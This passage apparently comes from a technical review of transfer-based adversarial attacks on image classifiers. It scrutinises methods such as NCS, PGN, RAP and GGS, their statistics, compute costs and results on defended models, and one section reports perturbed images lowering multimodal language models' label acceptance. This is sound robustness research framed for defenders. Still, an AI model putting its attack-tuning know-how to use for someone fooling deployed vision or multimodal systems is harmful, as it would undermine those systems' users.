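These are upper bounds, and the actual errors may be far smaller. They suggest that replacing the search with one step is the smallest of NCS's problems. At RAP's radius of 16 levels, the one-step bound would be 44 times as large, which may be why extra inner steps helped RAP.

A poor inner solution can also do only limited damage. The shifted neighbour stays within 2.4 levels of its starting point, so even a shift in exactly the wrong direction ends at most 4.8 levels per pixel from the exact solution. Random sampling already scatters the neighbours much more widely than that.

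### The cosine-similarity test

To test their approximations directly, Qiu and colleagues ran the attack on Inception-v3 with ten neighbours per step, saved every gradient, and computed the cosine similarity between each approximated gradient and the true one. They report that similarity was high for both rules and consistently higher for the refined one, but they plot the values without giving the numbers.

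The cosine similarity values would be useful because they could indicate how much of the possible first-order drop a sign step based on the stored gradient achieves. If the entries of the two gradients were jointly normal with mean zero, that share would equal the cosine similarity, so 0.25 would mean a quarter of the drop and 0.9 would mean 90% of it.

The test also has a flaw that can make a useless guess look accurate. The attack computes the "true" gradient after shifting the neighbour, so the guess affects the gradient it is checked against. For example, a single pixel at the top of a smooth peak has a gradient of zero, which falls by 0.1 for every level the pixel rises. If the guess is positive, the attack shifts the pixel down by 2.4 levels, where the gradient is +0.24; if the guess is negative, it shifts the pixel up by the same amount, where the gradient is −0.24, so either guess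 appears correct. A fair test would compute the gradient at the neighbour before the shift, but this would require one extra gradient per neighbour.

The refined rule's higher score is also hard to reconcile with its formula. At the second step, its estimate is the exact opposite of the original rule's, so the two cannot both resemble the true gradient. For later steps, suppose that all gradients have the same length and that the previous step's gradient has a similarity of 0.3 to the current one. The refined estimate can then beat 0.3 only if the gradient from two steps ago has a similarity of more than 0.65 to the current one, over twice that of the previous step's gradient.

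That could happen if gradients alternated from step to step, or if the test took the difference in the opposite order from the printed formula. Which explanation is right matters because an estimate that really resembled the gradient would make the refined rule step down the loss, whereas the printed rule often steps up.

### How long the shift should be

With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and six target models, transfer rose as γ increased to 0.15ε and fell sharply once γ reached 0.2ε. Those two settings differ by 0.8 levels per pixel.

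Such sensitivity would be surprising if the direction of the shift were uninformative. Random sampling alone displaces a pixel by a root-mean-square 18.5 levels. Adding an unrelated shift of 2.4 levels raises this to 18.6, and adding one of 3.2 levels raises it to 18.8. A change of under 1% should hardly affect transfer. The shift probably moves neighbours in a direction to which the loss is unusually sensitive, so the stored gradients seem to contain useful information about the current surroundings. This is better evidence for PGIA than the cosine test, although it does not show whether the useful direction is up or down.

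Nor does it show that approximation error causes the fall beyond 0.2ε. An exact search might also transfer worse at a radius of 3.2 levels. Qiu and colleagues report no transfer results for an accurately solved inner problem with everything else unchanged, and their 2025 comparison of fresh and reused gradients may have changed the direction of the shift as well. A few variants of NCS would separate the errors:

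| Change to NCS | What it would test | Gradients per image |
|---|---|---|
| Shift by random signs | Whether the stored direction helps | 200 |
| Reverse the shift | Whether it should go up or down the loss | 200 |
| Keep the same 20 random displacements at every step | The error from drawing new neighbours | 200 |
| Shift down a fresh gradient | The total error from reusing gradients | 400 |
| Search with ten short, fresh steps | The error from taking only one step | 2,200 |

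### Flatness and transfer across nine attacks

A better inner solution is only worth having if it leads to a flatter maximum and flatter maxima transfer better. To test the link between flatness and transfer, Qiu and colleagues made adversarial versions of 100 images with nine attacks on each of two surrogates. They then computed the surrogate's loss at 100 random points around each finished image. They measured unevenness in two ways: by the standard deviation of these losses, and by the loss slope, which is the average change in loss per unit of distance. The results for ResNet-50 were:

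| Attack | Standard deviation | Loss slope | Average transfer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 0.408 | 0.440 | 58.3 |
| NI-FGSM | 0.408 | 0.400 | 62.8 |
| PI-FGSM | 0.404 | 0.335 | 68.6 |
| EMI-FGSM | 0.395 | 0.369 | 79.1 |
| VMI-FGSM | 0.402 | 0.349 | 79.3 |
| RAP | 0.394 | 0.065 | 79.6 |
| VNI-FGSM | 0.397 | 0.318 | 83.9 |
| PGN | 0.394 | 0.100 | 89.4 |
| NCS | 0.394 | 0.063 | 94.0 |

The rank correlation between loss slope and transfer is −0.90 on ResNet-50 and −0.87 on Inception-v3. For standard deviation, the paper reports −0.92 and −1, but its data give −0.88 and −0.95. The correlation on Inception-v3 cannot be −1, because PI-FGSM had a lower standard deviation than VMI-FGSM but transferred less (66.0% against 71.5%). With the corrected values, standard deviation is the better predictor on Inception-v3 but not on ResNet-50, so the claim that it is the more indicative measure has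 little support.

Ranks also don't show how small some of the differences are. On ResNet-50, the standard deviations of the five flattest attacks lie between 0.394 and 0.397. Estimates from 100 points per image and 100 images probably have errors about as large as these differences, unless every attack used the same random displacements. The loss slope varies sevenfold and is more informative.

There are also clear cases where a lower slope did not go with better transfer. On ResNet-50, RAP reached flatter regions than PGN (a slope of 0.065 against 0.100) but transferred ten points less. VNI-FGSM's slope was nearly five times RAP's, yet it transferred four points more than RAP. On Inception-v3, RAP again had a lower slope than PGN and transferred about ten points less.

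Extra sampling does not explain the whole pattern. Without the three attacks that compute only ten gradients per image, the correlation with slope is still −0.83 on ResNet-50 and −0.77 on Inception-v3. Only six attacks remain, however, so even the correlation of −0.83 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The comparison doesn't control for how high a loss each attack reaches. Qiu and colleagues treat the attacks as equally strong because every image fooled its surrogate, but one image can fool it narrowly and another by a wide margin. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* plots loss surfaces averaged over 32 images, in which GGS reaches a higher loss than PGN on the surrogate and stays about as flat. GGS also transfers better, which flatness alone would not have predicted.

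### Fan and colleagues' bound

Fan and colleagues dispute the belief that flatter images necessarily transfer better. Write J′ for the target's loss, D = J′ − J for the difference between the two models' losses, and δ = z − x for the perturbation. Averaged over images, their bound is

D(z)² ≤ [ D(x)² + C‖δ‖²‖∇D(x)‖² ] + (1 + C)‖δ‖²‖∇J(z)‖² + 2‖δ‖² (|H₁₁| + … + |Hₙₙ|).

C is a constant between 0 and 1 that depends on the distribution of natural images, and the last term uses the second derivatives of J at z. The part in square brackets describes how much the models differ on clean images. For a perturbation of a given size, the attack can't change this part, but it can reduce the gradient term, which measures flatness, and the curvature term.

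In this account, an image with a small gradient can look flat but still have a poor bound because its curvature is high. Fan and colleagues illustrate this with the function sin(x²), where the point with the smallest gradient does not minimise the sum of the gradient and curvature terms. They conclude that flatness contributes to transfer but does not guarantee it.

The disagreement is partly about definitions. RAP and NCS define flatness over a neighbourhood, so high curvature counts as unevenness. Under that definition, the curvature term is one more reason to look for flat maxima.

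The curvature term may also matter less than the argument needs. The theorem assumes a surrogate whose scores are linear in the pixels until a unit switches on or off. With two classes and probability p on the wrong label, the sum of the second derivatives is (1 − p)/p times the squared length of the gradient. The two are equal at p = 0.5, but at p = 0.99 the curvature is about 1% of the squared gradient. For an image that the surrogate confidently misclassifies, the attack could improve the bound almost only by reducing the gradient. This calculation leaves out the curvature that switching units add.

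The bound is also very loose at the usual budget. It requires a small ‖δ‖², but a perturbation that uses the whole budget has a squared length of about 1,056. Fan and colleagues answer that the attack takes many small steps, but even one step of 1.6/255 has a squared length of about 10.6. The proof also assumes that the surrogate's and the target's gradients broadly agree at the adversarial image. This is partly circular, because the justification is that such images usually transfer to some extent, and transfer is what the theorem is meant to explain.

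Their attack, TPA, tries to

maximise over z in B(x, ε) the value of [ J(z) − λ × the average of ‖∇J(u)‖₂ over random neighbours u ].

The penalty is also meant to limit curvature, because a gradient that is close to zero throughout a neighbourhood can't change quickly there. Fan and colleagues contrast TPA with attacks such as PGN, which they say penalise the gradient only at the image, but PGN penalises it at random neighbours too. The main difference is that TPA raises the loss at the image, whereas PGN raises it at the neighbours.

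TPA also tests the effect of approximation error fairly cleanly. Like PGN, it replaces second derivatives with a difference between two gradients taken a distance k apart. It divides that difference by k, so changing k doesn't change the weight of the penalty. With a ResNet-50 surrogate and half the usual budget, transfer fell as k rose from 0.01 to 0.09, which Fan and colleagues attribute to the growing error. PGN also did slightly better with exact second derivatives than with the finite difference. Accuracy seems to help when an attack penalises the gradient, but neither experiment tested an inner search.

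TPA's success does little to weaken the case for flatness, because the attack explicitly searches for flat regions. The evidence that it finds flat regions but transfers poorly comes from Qiu and colleagues' 2025 revision, where it did worse than RAP from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3. In Fan and colleagues' own tests on the same pair of models, TPA reached 98.7% and RAP 93.8%. The two sets of tests used different images, but that alone would not obviously reverse the order. Until someone explains the discrepancy, TPA is a weak counterexample to the claim that flatness helps transfer.

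### Does the shift help at all?

Before explaining why PGIA works, we need to establish that it does, and published results disagree even on how NCS compares with PGN. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Qiu and colleagues report that NCS averages 2.6 points higher than PGN over six normally trained targets, while *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* reports that it averages 8.2 points lower on the same six models. The disagreement comes almost entirely from NCS, which averages 89.3% in the first paper and 78.8% in the second, since PGN's averages are nearly identical (86.7% and 87.0%).

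In the GGS paper, NCS scores 8.6 points higher than PGN with Inception-v3 as the surrogate but 2.1 points lower with ResNet-50, over five normally trained targets for each surrogate. These differences are far larger than the variation between random runs that Qiu and colleagues or the GGS paper report. Different pretrained weights or implementations of the shift could be responsible.

*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* reports results that suggest the shift may do harm. Momentum with 20 plain random neighbours trailed PGN by 2.3 to 6.9 points, while NCS trailed it by 6.2 to 9.8 points on normally trained targets. This is weak evidence at most, because the random neighbours may have come from a wider region than NCS's.

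### Weaker points, wider spread or a look ahead

If the shift does help, the official explanation is that it finds points where the attack is weaker. RAP gives this some support, since it improved with more inner steps. But if the explanation is right, the shift should work best when it reliably lowers the loss. The refined rule, as printed, often raises it, yet transferred better than the original rule.

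Another explanation is that the shift spreads the neighbours out. Qiu and colleagues found that the neighbours' losses on Inception-v3 varied much more under the shift than under random sampling, and they argue that this keeps the penalty on the standard deviation effective. They also found that transfer to most targets improved as the penalty's weight λ rose to its default and declined beyond it, which is puzzling because the penalty has almost no influence at the default.

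Spread could still help without the penalty, because the attack would average over more varied gradients. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* adopts this view and compares three ways of choosing neighbours for a momentum attack. Its own sampling method produced more varied losses than either NCS's conditional sampling or random sampling. As printed, this method also moves neighbours towards higher loss.

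The upward shift may explain the spread. With two classes, cross-entropy is ln(1 + eˢ), where s is the wrong label's score minus the correct label's score. Take three neighbours with s at −1, 1 and 3:

| Shift in s | Losses | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Down by 2 | 0.05, 0.31, 1.31 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.31, 1.31, 3.05 | 1.13 |
| Up by 2 | 1.31, 3.05, 5.01 | 1.51 |

The scores are equally far apart in all three rows, but the losses spread out as they rise because cross-entropy is nearly flat where the model is confidently correct and rises almost linearly where it is confidently wrong. More varied losses therefore do not prove that the neighbours are more varied. They may show only that the shift went up, which would favour the third explanation, that the stored gradient works as a look-ahead.

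GGS's sampling test helps to separate the effect of looking ahead from that of spreading out the samples. Looking ahead along the previous gradient beat random sampling, but looking ahead along the sum of the gradients so far did worse, so looking ahead is not enough on its own. The GGS paper also compares each neighbour's gradient with the average for the step. When the sum guided the sampling, the later gradients closely resembled the average, so each new neighbour contributed little. They resembled the average less when the previous gradient guided the sampling.

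This result also casts doubt on cosine similarity as a measure of approximation quality, because the version with the most consistent gradients transferred worst. If a stored gradient predicted the next one perfectly, every neighbour would move in the same direction, and sampling 20 of them would add little information.

Looking ahead while keeping the neighbours varied accounts for most of these results, including GGS's large gain. The main evidence against this explanation is that AFA transferred better with gradients taken at points with lower loss than at points with higher loss.

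## Computing cost against attack strength

Qiu and colleagues published the most direct comparison of cost and success in 2024, when they introduced NCS. It shows the field as it stood that year. The table covers the images they made on an Inception-v3 surrogate. The last column averages their results for six normally trained targets, including Inception-v4:

| Attack | Backpropagations per image | Success on Inception-v4 (%) | Average of six targets (%) |
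|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 49.7 | 52.2 |
| NI-FGSM | 10 | 62.7 | 62.2 |
| PI-FGSM | 10 | 67.9 | 65.8 |
| VMI-FGSM | 200 | 75.2 | 70.9 |
| VNI-FGSM | 200 | 80.9 | 76.9 |
| EMI-FGSM | 200 | 82.5 | 79.4 |
| RAP | 3,100 | 74.2 | 77.5 |
| PGN | 400 | 90.6 | 86.7 |
| NCS | 200 | 91.2 | 89.3 |

On these figures, only PI-FGSM and NCS are worth running. Each of the other attacks succeeds less often than one of these two while computing at least as many gradients. NCS computes 20 times as many gradients as PI-FGSM and cuts the share of images that Inception-v4 still classifies correctly from 32.1% to 8.8%. Success also depends heavily on how an attack uses its gradients, varying by 18 points among the attacks that compute 10 gradients and by 16 points among those that compute 200.

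Some of the gradient counts are approximate. VMI-FGSM and VNI-FGSM actually take 210, and EMI-FGSM takes 110 at its default settings, but Qiu and colleagues raised this to 200 for the comparison. The count for RAP looks 300 too low. They ran 400 outer steps, with ten inner steps in each outer step after the late start at step 100, which makes 100 + 300 × 11 = 3,400 gradients. Their count apparently leaves out the outer gradient in each step after the late start.

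RAP's inner loop is only partly why it needs so many gradients, since it also ran 400 outer steps while the other attacks ran ten. With ten outer steps and no late start, it would need only 110 gradients but would perform badly, because it makes slow progress in the early steps. The Inception-v4 results also understate RAP's overall strength, since it did worse than VMI-FGSM on that target but better than both VMI-FGSM and VNI-FGSM on average.

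### How large the lead over PGN is

NCS beat PGN on Inception-v4 by 0.6 percentage points, or six of the 1,000 images. Suppose NCS alone fools 33 images and PGN alone fools 27 others. The standard error of the difference is then about √60 images, or 0.8 percentage points, so another sample of photographs could easily reverse the order.

The lead was 7.9 points (86.4% against 78.5%) for transfer from ResNet-50 to Inception-ResNet-v2. Even if the two attacks disagreed on 150 images, the standard error would be only 1.2 points, so random variation in which images were chosen can't explain the lead.

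NCS led PGN by more when the surrogate and target came from different families. The lead was 2.0 to 7.9 points when one was an Inception network and the other a ResNet, and 0 to 1.8 points when both were Inception networks or both were ResNets. Part of this difference is a ceiling effect, since PGN already succeeded on at least 88% of the images when both networks came from the same family. The pairing in the table, Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, is therefore one of the least informative for comparing the two attacks.

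### Defended models

Qiu and colleagues write that NCS significantly improves success on "all robust models", but their own results contain exceptions. The table gives success rates in percent from Inception-v3. HGD and NRP are networks that try to remove the perturbation before classification. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote:

| Attack | Hardened Inception-v3 | HGD | NRP | Feature denoising | Randomised smoothing |
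|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNI-FGSM | 44.4 | 48.2 | 40.8 | 55.2 | 71.1 |
| EMI-FGSM | 33.5 | 39.4 | 36.7 | 55.8 | 71.8 |
| RAP | 16.3 | 30.6 | 27.5 | 56.0 | 71.4 |
| PGN | 65.0 | 70.6 | 59.8 | 58.0 | 59.6 |
| NCS | 71.1 | 74.3 | 62.6 | 60.3 | 59.7 |

Against randomised smoothing, NCS trailed VNI-FGSM, EMI-FGSM and RAP by 11 to 12 points, and by 15 to 18 with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. PGN did just as badly. This is odd because both attacks average gradients over very noisy copies of the image, so they might be expected to cope well with added noise. Qiu and colleagues offer no explanation. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, NCS also did slightly worse than PGN against feature denoising (58.2% versus 59.7%).

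Peng and colleagues also tested a smoothed classifier, again with attacks crafted on Inception-v3. Their success rates were lower and followed a more familiar order, with 28.7% for MI-FGSM, 33.0% for VMI-FGSM, 36.9% for PGN and 37.7% for ResPA. The lower rates may reflect a different definition of success. Qiu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the target returns any label other than the true one, whereas Peng and colleagues count the images whose predicted label changes. The two definitions agree only if the model classifies every clean image correctly.

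Suppose a defended model gets 300 of 1,000 clean images wrong. An attack makes it misclassify another 200 and changes the wrong label on 100 of the original 300. The first definition gives a 50% success rate and the second gives 30%. Peng and colleagues say that their models classify the clean images almost perfectly, but that may not hold for a smoothed classifier, which has to classify noisy copies. But the choice of definition can't explain why the attacks rank in a different order.

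Pre-existing errors might also explain why the attacks' success rates against feature denoising lie within about five points of each other, although they range from 16% to 71% on the hardened Inception-v3. Many of the "successes" may be images that the model misclassifies even without an attack. Reporting a clean error rate next to each result would show whether this is the case.

Defences also shrink the gap between newer attacks. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, GGS led PGN by an average of 5.6 points over nine models. When seven defences were each placed in front of those models, the lead averaged less than two points. GGS was 3 to 5 points ahead against simple image processing, such as JPEG compression or random resizing, but slightly behind against NRP (60.6% against 61.3%) and further behind against DiffPure.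 A defender therefore needs to test with more than one attack, since none is the strongest against every defence.

### What a fair comparison needs

Attacks with the same settings can use different amounts of computation. Peng and colleagues gave every sampling attack five neighbours "to ensure a fair comparison", but VMI-FGSM then computes 60 gradients per image, PGN 100 and ResPA 110. They also made every attack sample within 1.5ε, the radius at which ResPA works best on convolutional targets but half the radius that PGN's designers chose. These choices could easily explain ResPA's average lead over PGN, which is at most one point in their tests on single surrogates.

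The GGS paper instead runs most attacks at their published settings, so PGN uses twice as many gradients as GGS. This shows that GGS does better with fewer gradients, but not how much better it would do with the same number.

A fairer test would fix the number of gradients but allow each attack a different split between steps and neighbours. With 400 gradients, for example, an attack could take 10 steps with 40 neighbours, 20 steps with 20 neighbours or 400 steps with one. The 2025 revision of NCS did part of this. It doubled MEF's steps to match PGN's 400 gradients, which widened MEF's lead. However, PGN kept its usual split and might also have improved with a different one.

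Tuning is harder to equalise. Qiu and colleagues chose the sampling radius, the length of the shift and the penalty weight for NCS based on its success against six target models, but ran PGN with the settings from its own paper. They reported success on normally trained targets as the main result. An attack tuned on the test used to evaluate it has an advantage over one tuned elsewhere. To remove that advantage, researchers would have to give every attack the same number of tuning runs, on images and target models excluded from the final comparison.

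Two attacks with the same perturbation budget can still change an image by different amounts, but this seems to matter little here. The GGS paper measured the average length of the perturbations from four recent attacks and found values between 17.3 and 18.4, a difference of about 6%.

### Running time and memory

The same paper reports how many images per second each attack processes on a ResNet-50 surrogate. Multiplying that speed by the number of gradients per image shows how well the count predicts the time:

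| Attack | Gradients per image | Images per second | Gradients per second | Time for 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 43.5 | 435 | 23 s |
| VMI-FGSM | 210 | 4.7 | 987 | 213 s |
| GGS | 200 | 4.9 | 980 | 204 s |
| PGN | 400 | 2.5 | 1,000 | 400 s |
| RAP | 2,800 | 0.25 | 700 | 4,000 s |

The gradient count predicts the running time almost exactly for the three attacks that sample neighbours, but it overestimates the speed advantage of the attacks that compute the fewest gradients. MI-FGSM computes a twentieth as many gradients as GGS but runs only nine times as fast, probably because fixed work such as loading images takes up a larger share of its time.

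Small differences in speed are not reliable in these measurements. MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM do almost the same computation, yet NI-FGSM ran 9% faster on ResNet-50 and 21% slower on Inception-v3. The paper's claim that GGS is the fastest of the sampling attacks is therefore poorly supported, because it is based on a difference between 4.9 and 4.7 images per second.

The count is also misleading when attacks compute different things in one pass. BMAT, a 2026 attack by Liu and colleagues, adjusts the surrogate's weights as well as the image. They say that this adds no backward passes compared with an ordinary attack, but each pass does more work because it also computes weight gradients. In a typical layer, the forward pass, the gradient for the layer's input and the gradient for its weights each take about the same amount of arithmetic. One BMAT pass therefore takes roughly one and a half times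 as much arithmetic as an ordinary one, a difference that is included in running time but not in the count.

Most of the attacks use similar amounts of memory. On ResNet-50 with batches of 64 images, MI-FGSM used 8.4 GB, GGS 8.8 GB and PGN 8.9 GB. RAP used 21.3 GB for only 16 images, about ten times as much per image. RAP's algorithm does not require this much memory, so the implementation is probably the cause, and it may also have slowed RAP down.

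The GGS paper gives no timings for NCS. If NCS stores 43 MB of old gradients per image, a batch of 64 would need an extra 2.7 GB, about a third more than MI-FGSM uses.

### What happened when others ran NCS

A comparison by a rival group is not neutral, but it does remove the original designers' influence over the result. The table shows NCS's lead over PGN, in percentage points, as the two papers report it. A negative number means that PGN did better:

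| Surrogate | Target | Qiu and colleagues | The GGS paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | +2.0 | +13.4 |
| Inception-v3 | DenseNet-121 | +2.2 | +5.1 |
| Inception-v3 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | +1.8 | +3.3 |
| Inception-v3 | ViT-B | +6.3 | +9.3 |
| ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | +3.4 | −4.8 |
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | +0.7 | −4.3 |
| ResNet-50 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | +7.9 | −5.0 |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-B | +4.5 | +3.9 |

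In the GGS paper, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, NCS kept its lead over PGN only on ViT-B. The largest lead over PGN that Qiu and colleagues report on a normally trained network in their main results is 7.9 points. In the GGS paper, that lead became a five-point deficit.

The two groups probably used different versions of ResNet-50. Both ran MI-FGSM in the same way, and it has few settings to get wrong. With Inception-v3 as the source model, it fooled ResNet-50 on 55.3% of images in Qiu and colleagues' tests but only 32.1% in the GGS paper's. On DenseNet-121 the rates were much closer, at 56.0% and 49.6%. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from ResNet-50 itself, which must have been considerably harder to fool in the GGS paper's tests.

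NCS also fooled it less often when it was the surrogate, on 96.2% of images instead of 100%. NCS's settings may suit one set of weights better than another. The GGS paper lists its settings for the attacks in its main comparison but not for NCS, so it is hard to be sure.

The same problem makes absolute success rates useless for comparing attacks across papers. PGN's success rate from Inception-v3 to ResNet-50 is 86.2% in Qiu and colleagues' results, 73.4% in Peng and colleagues' and 56.0% in the GGS paper. Peng and colleagues used different images, fewer neighbours and a smaller radius, but the other two papers both used 20 neighbours within 3ε. An attack that scored 80% in one of these papers could therefore be better or worse than PGN. Every paper should report a plain MI-FGSM result for each pair of source and target models, so that readers can tell whether a high success rate comes from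 a stronger attack or an easier target.

A benchmark that runs every attack on the same networks avoids this difficulty. The 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues does this, although it is not independent of the attacks' designers. Its results support the low-compute end of the curve, where using a hundred or more gradients instead of 10 makes an attack much stronger.

### Transformer and multimodal targets

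The lead on ViT-B is the best-supported result for NCS, since it appears in both papers and with both surrogates, and NCS computes half as many gradients as PGN. On PiT-S, another vision transformer, Qiu and colleagues found similar leads of 7.9 points with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and 7.6 with ResNet-50. NCS led by about four points on two networks built from fully connected layers.

Attacks made on convolutional networks still succeed much less often on transformers than on other convolutional networks. With 200 gradients, NCS succeeded 91.2% of the time on Inception-v4 and 56.8% on ViT-B. Changing the surrogate can help far more than changing the attack. On PiT-B, a larger version of PiT, GGS succeeded 39.7% of the time with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, 81.0% with ResNet-50 and 92.7% with ViT-B, though using ViT-B takes about two and a half times as long per image as using ResNet-50.

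BMAT's 2026 results include ten targets, three of which are transformers. Its averages cover a different mix of targets from those for NCS and GGS, so they can't be used to rank BMAT against either method.

The GGS paper also tests multimodal language models, which take both images and text. Its designers made images on ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and ViT-B together, then asked five models from 2024 whether each picture matched its correct label. Because every gradient passes through three surrogates, the costs are three times the usual ones:

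| Images | Backpropagations per image | Average share accepted as matching the label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 79.2 |
| MI-FGSM | 30 | 74.7 |
| RAP | 8,400 | 65.5 |
| PGN | 1,200 | 56.8 |
| GGS | 600 | 47.5 |

The attacks rank in the same order as they do on ordinary classifiers, which suggests that better transfer between classifiers carries over to these models. But answering yes or no about a given label is a different task from choosing among 1,000 classes. The models rejected a fifth of the clean images, and a perturbation of up to 16 levels visibly degrades a picture, so some rejections may not depend on the direction of the perturbation. Random noise of the same size would have been a useful control, though MI-FGSM partly serves as one, since its images obey the same limit and lowered acceptance by only 4.5 points. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and these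 figures are weak evidence of how the newer ones would do.

### Spending a fixed budget

A defender with a limited number of gradients can spend them on a better attack, on input transformations or on a second surrogate. Qiu and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of the three, starting from NCS on Inception-v3. DI, the random resizing, adds no backpropagations, and neither does TI, which smooths each gradient instead of actually shifting the image. SI averages over rescaled copies, and its cost here assumes the usual five:

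| Attack | Backpropagations per image | Inception-v4 (%) | Hardened Inception-v3 (%) | Hardened Inception-ResNet-v2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGN | 400 | 90.6 | 65.0 | 45.3 |
| NCS | 200 | 91.2 | 71.1 | 51.9 |
| NCS with DI | 200 | 92.4 | 81.8 | 67.0 |
| NCS with TI | 200 | 90.0 | 81.6 | 72.9 |
| NCS with SI | 1,000 | 93.6 | 77.4 | 57.6 |
| NCS on Inception-v3 and ResNet-50 | 400 | 94.9 | 82.1 | 70.7 |

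Random resizing gives the largest gain in attack success for the computation it adds. It raised success on the two hardened models by 10.7 and 15.1 points with almost no extra computation. This is one of the few results that three groups agree on. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, adding random resizing raised the average success rate of GGS from 82.1% to 90.1% over nine models, and that of ResPA from 84.6% to 91.0% over eight.

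TI did even better on the hardened Inception-ResNet-v2, but it lowered success on ResNet-50 from 88.2% to 83.4%. A defender who tests only hardened models might prefer TI. SI computes five times as many gradients as DI but did worse on both hardened models.

Adding a second surrogate doubles the computation but also strengthens the attack considerably. Adding ResNet-50 raised success on the hardened Inception-v3 by 11 points for NCS and by 10.7 to 13.5 points for VNI-FGSM, EMI-FGSM and RAP. These tests don't show how much a second surrogate would help an attack that already uses random resizing.

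For very large image sets, a trained generator may need less computation than any of these. CDA, an attack that Qiu and colleagues include for comparison, trains a network once and then produces each adversarial image in a single forward pass. From ResNet-50, it succeeded on 49.8% of images against the hardened Inception-v3, compared with 63.1% for NCS. Qiu and colleagues call NCS much more efficient because it needs no training, although in that passage they count 20 backpropagations for it instead of 200. They are probably right for 1,000 images, but training adds little computation per image when it is spread over millions.

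A model is vulnerable on an image if any attack within the budget fools it, so the relevant figure for a defender is the share of images on which at least one attack succeeds. Two attacks that each succeed on 60% of images might together succeed on anything from 60% to 100%. Papers report each attack separately, which hides the combined share, but a defender who keeps each attack's result for every image can work it out without computing another gradient.

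With 400 gradients per image, for instance, a defender could run NCS with random resizing once on Inception-v3 and once on ResNet-50, and count an image as vulnerable if either run succeeds. At the speeds in the GGS paper, 1,000 images would take about six minutes. It is not known whether this finds more weaknesses than one joint attack on both surrogates with the same amount of computation, and the answer may depend on the model under test.
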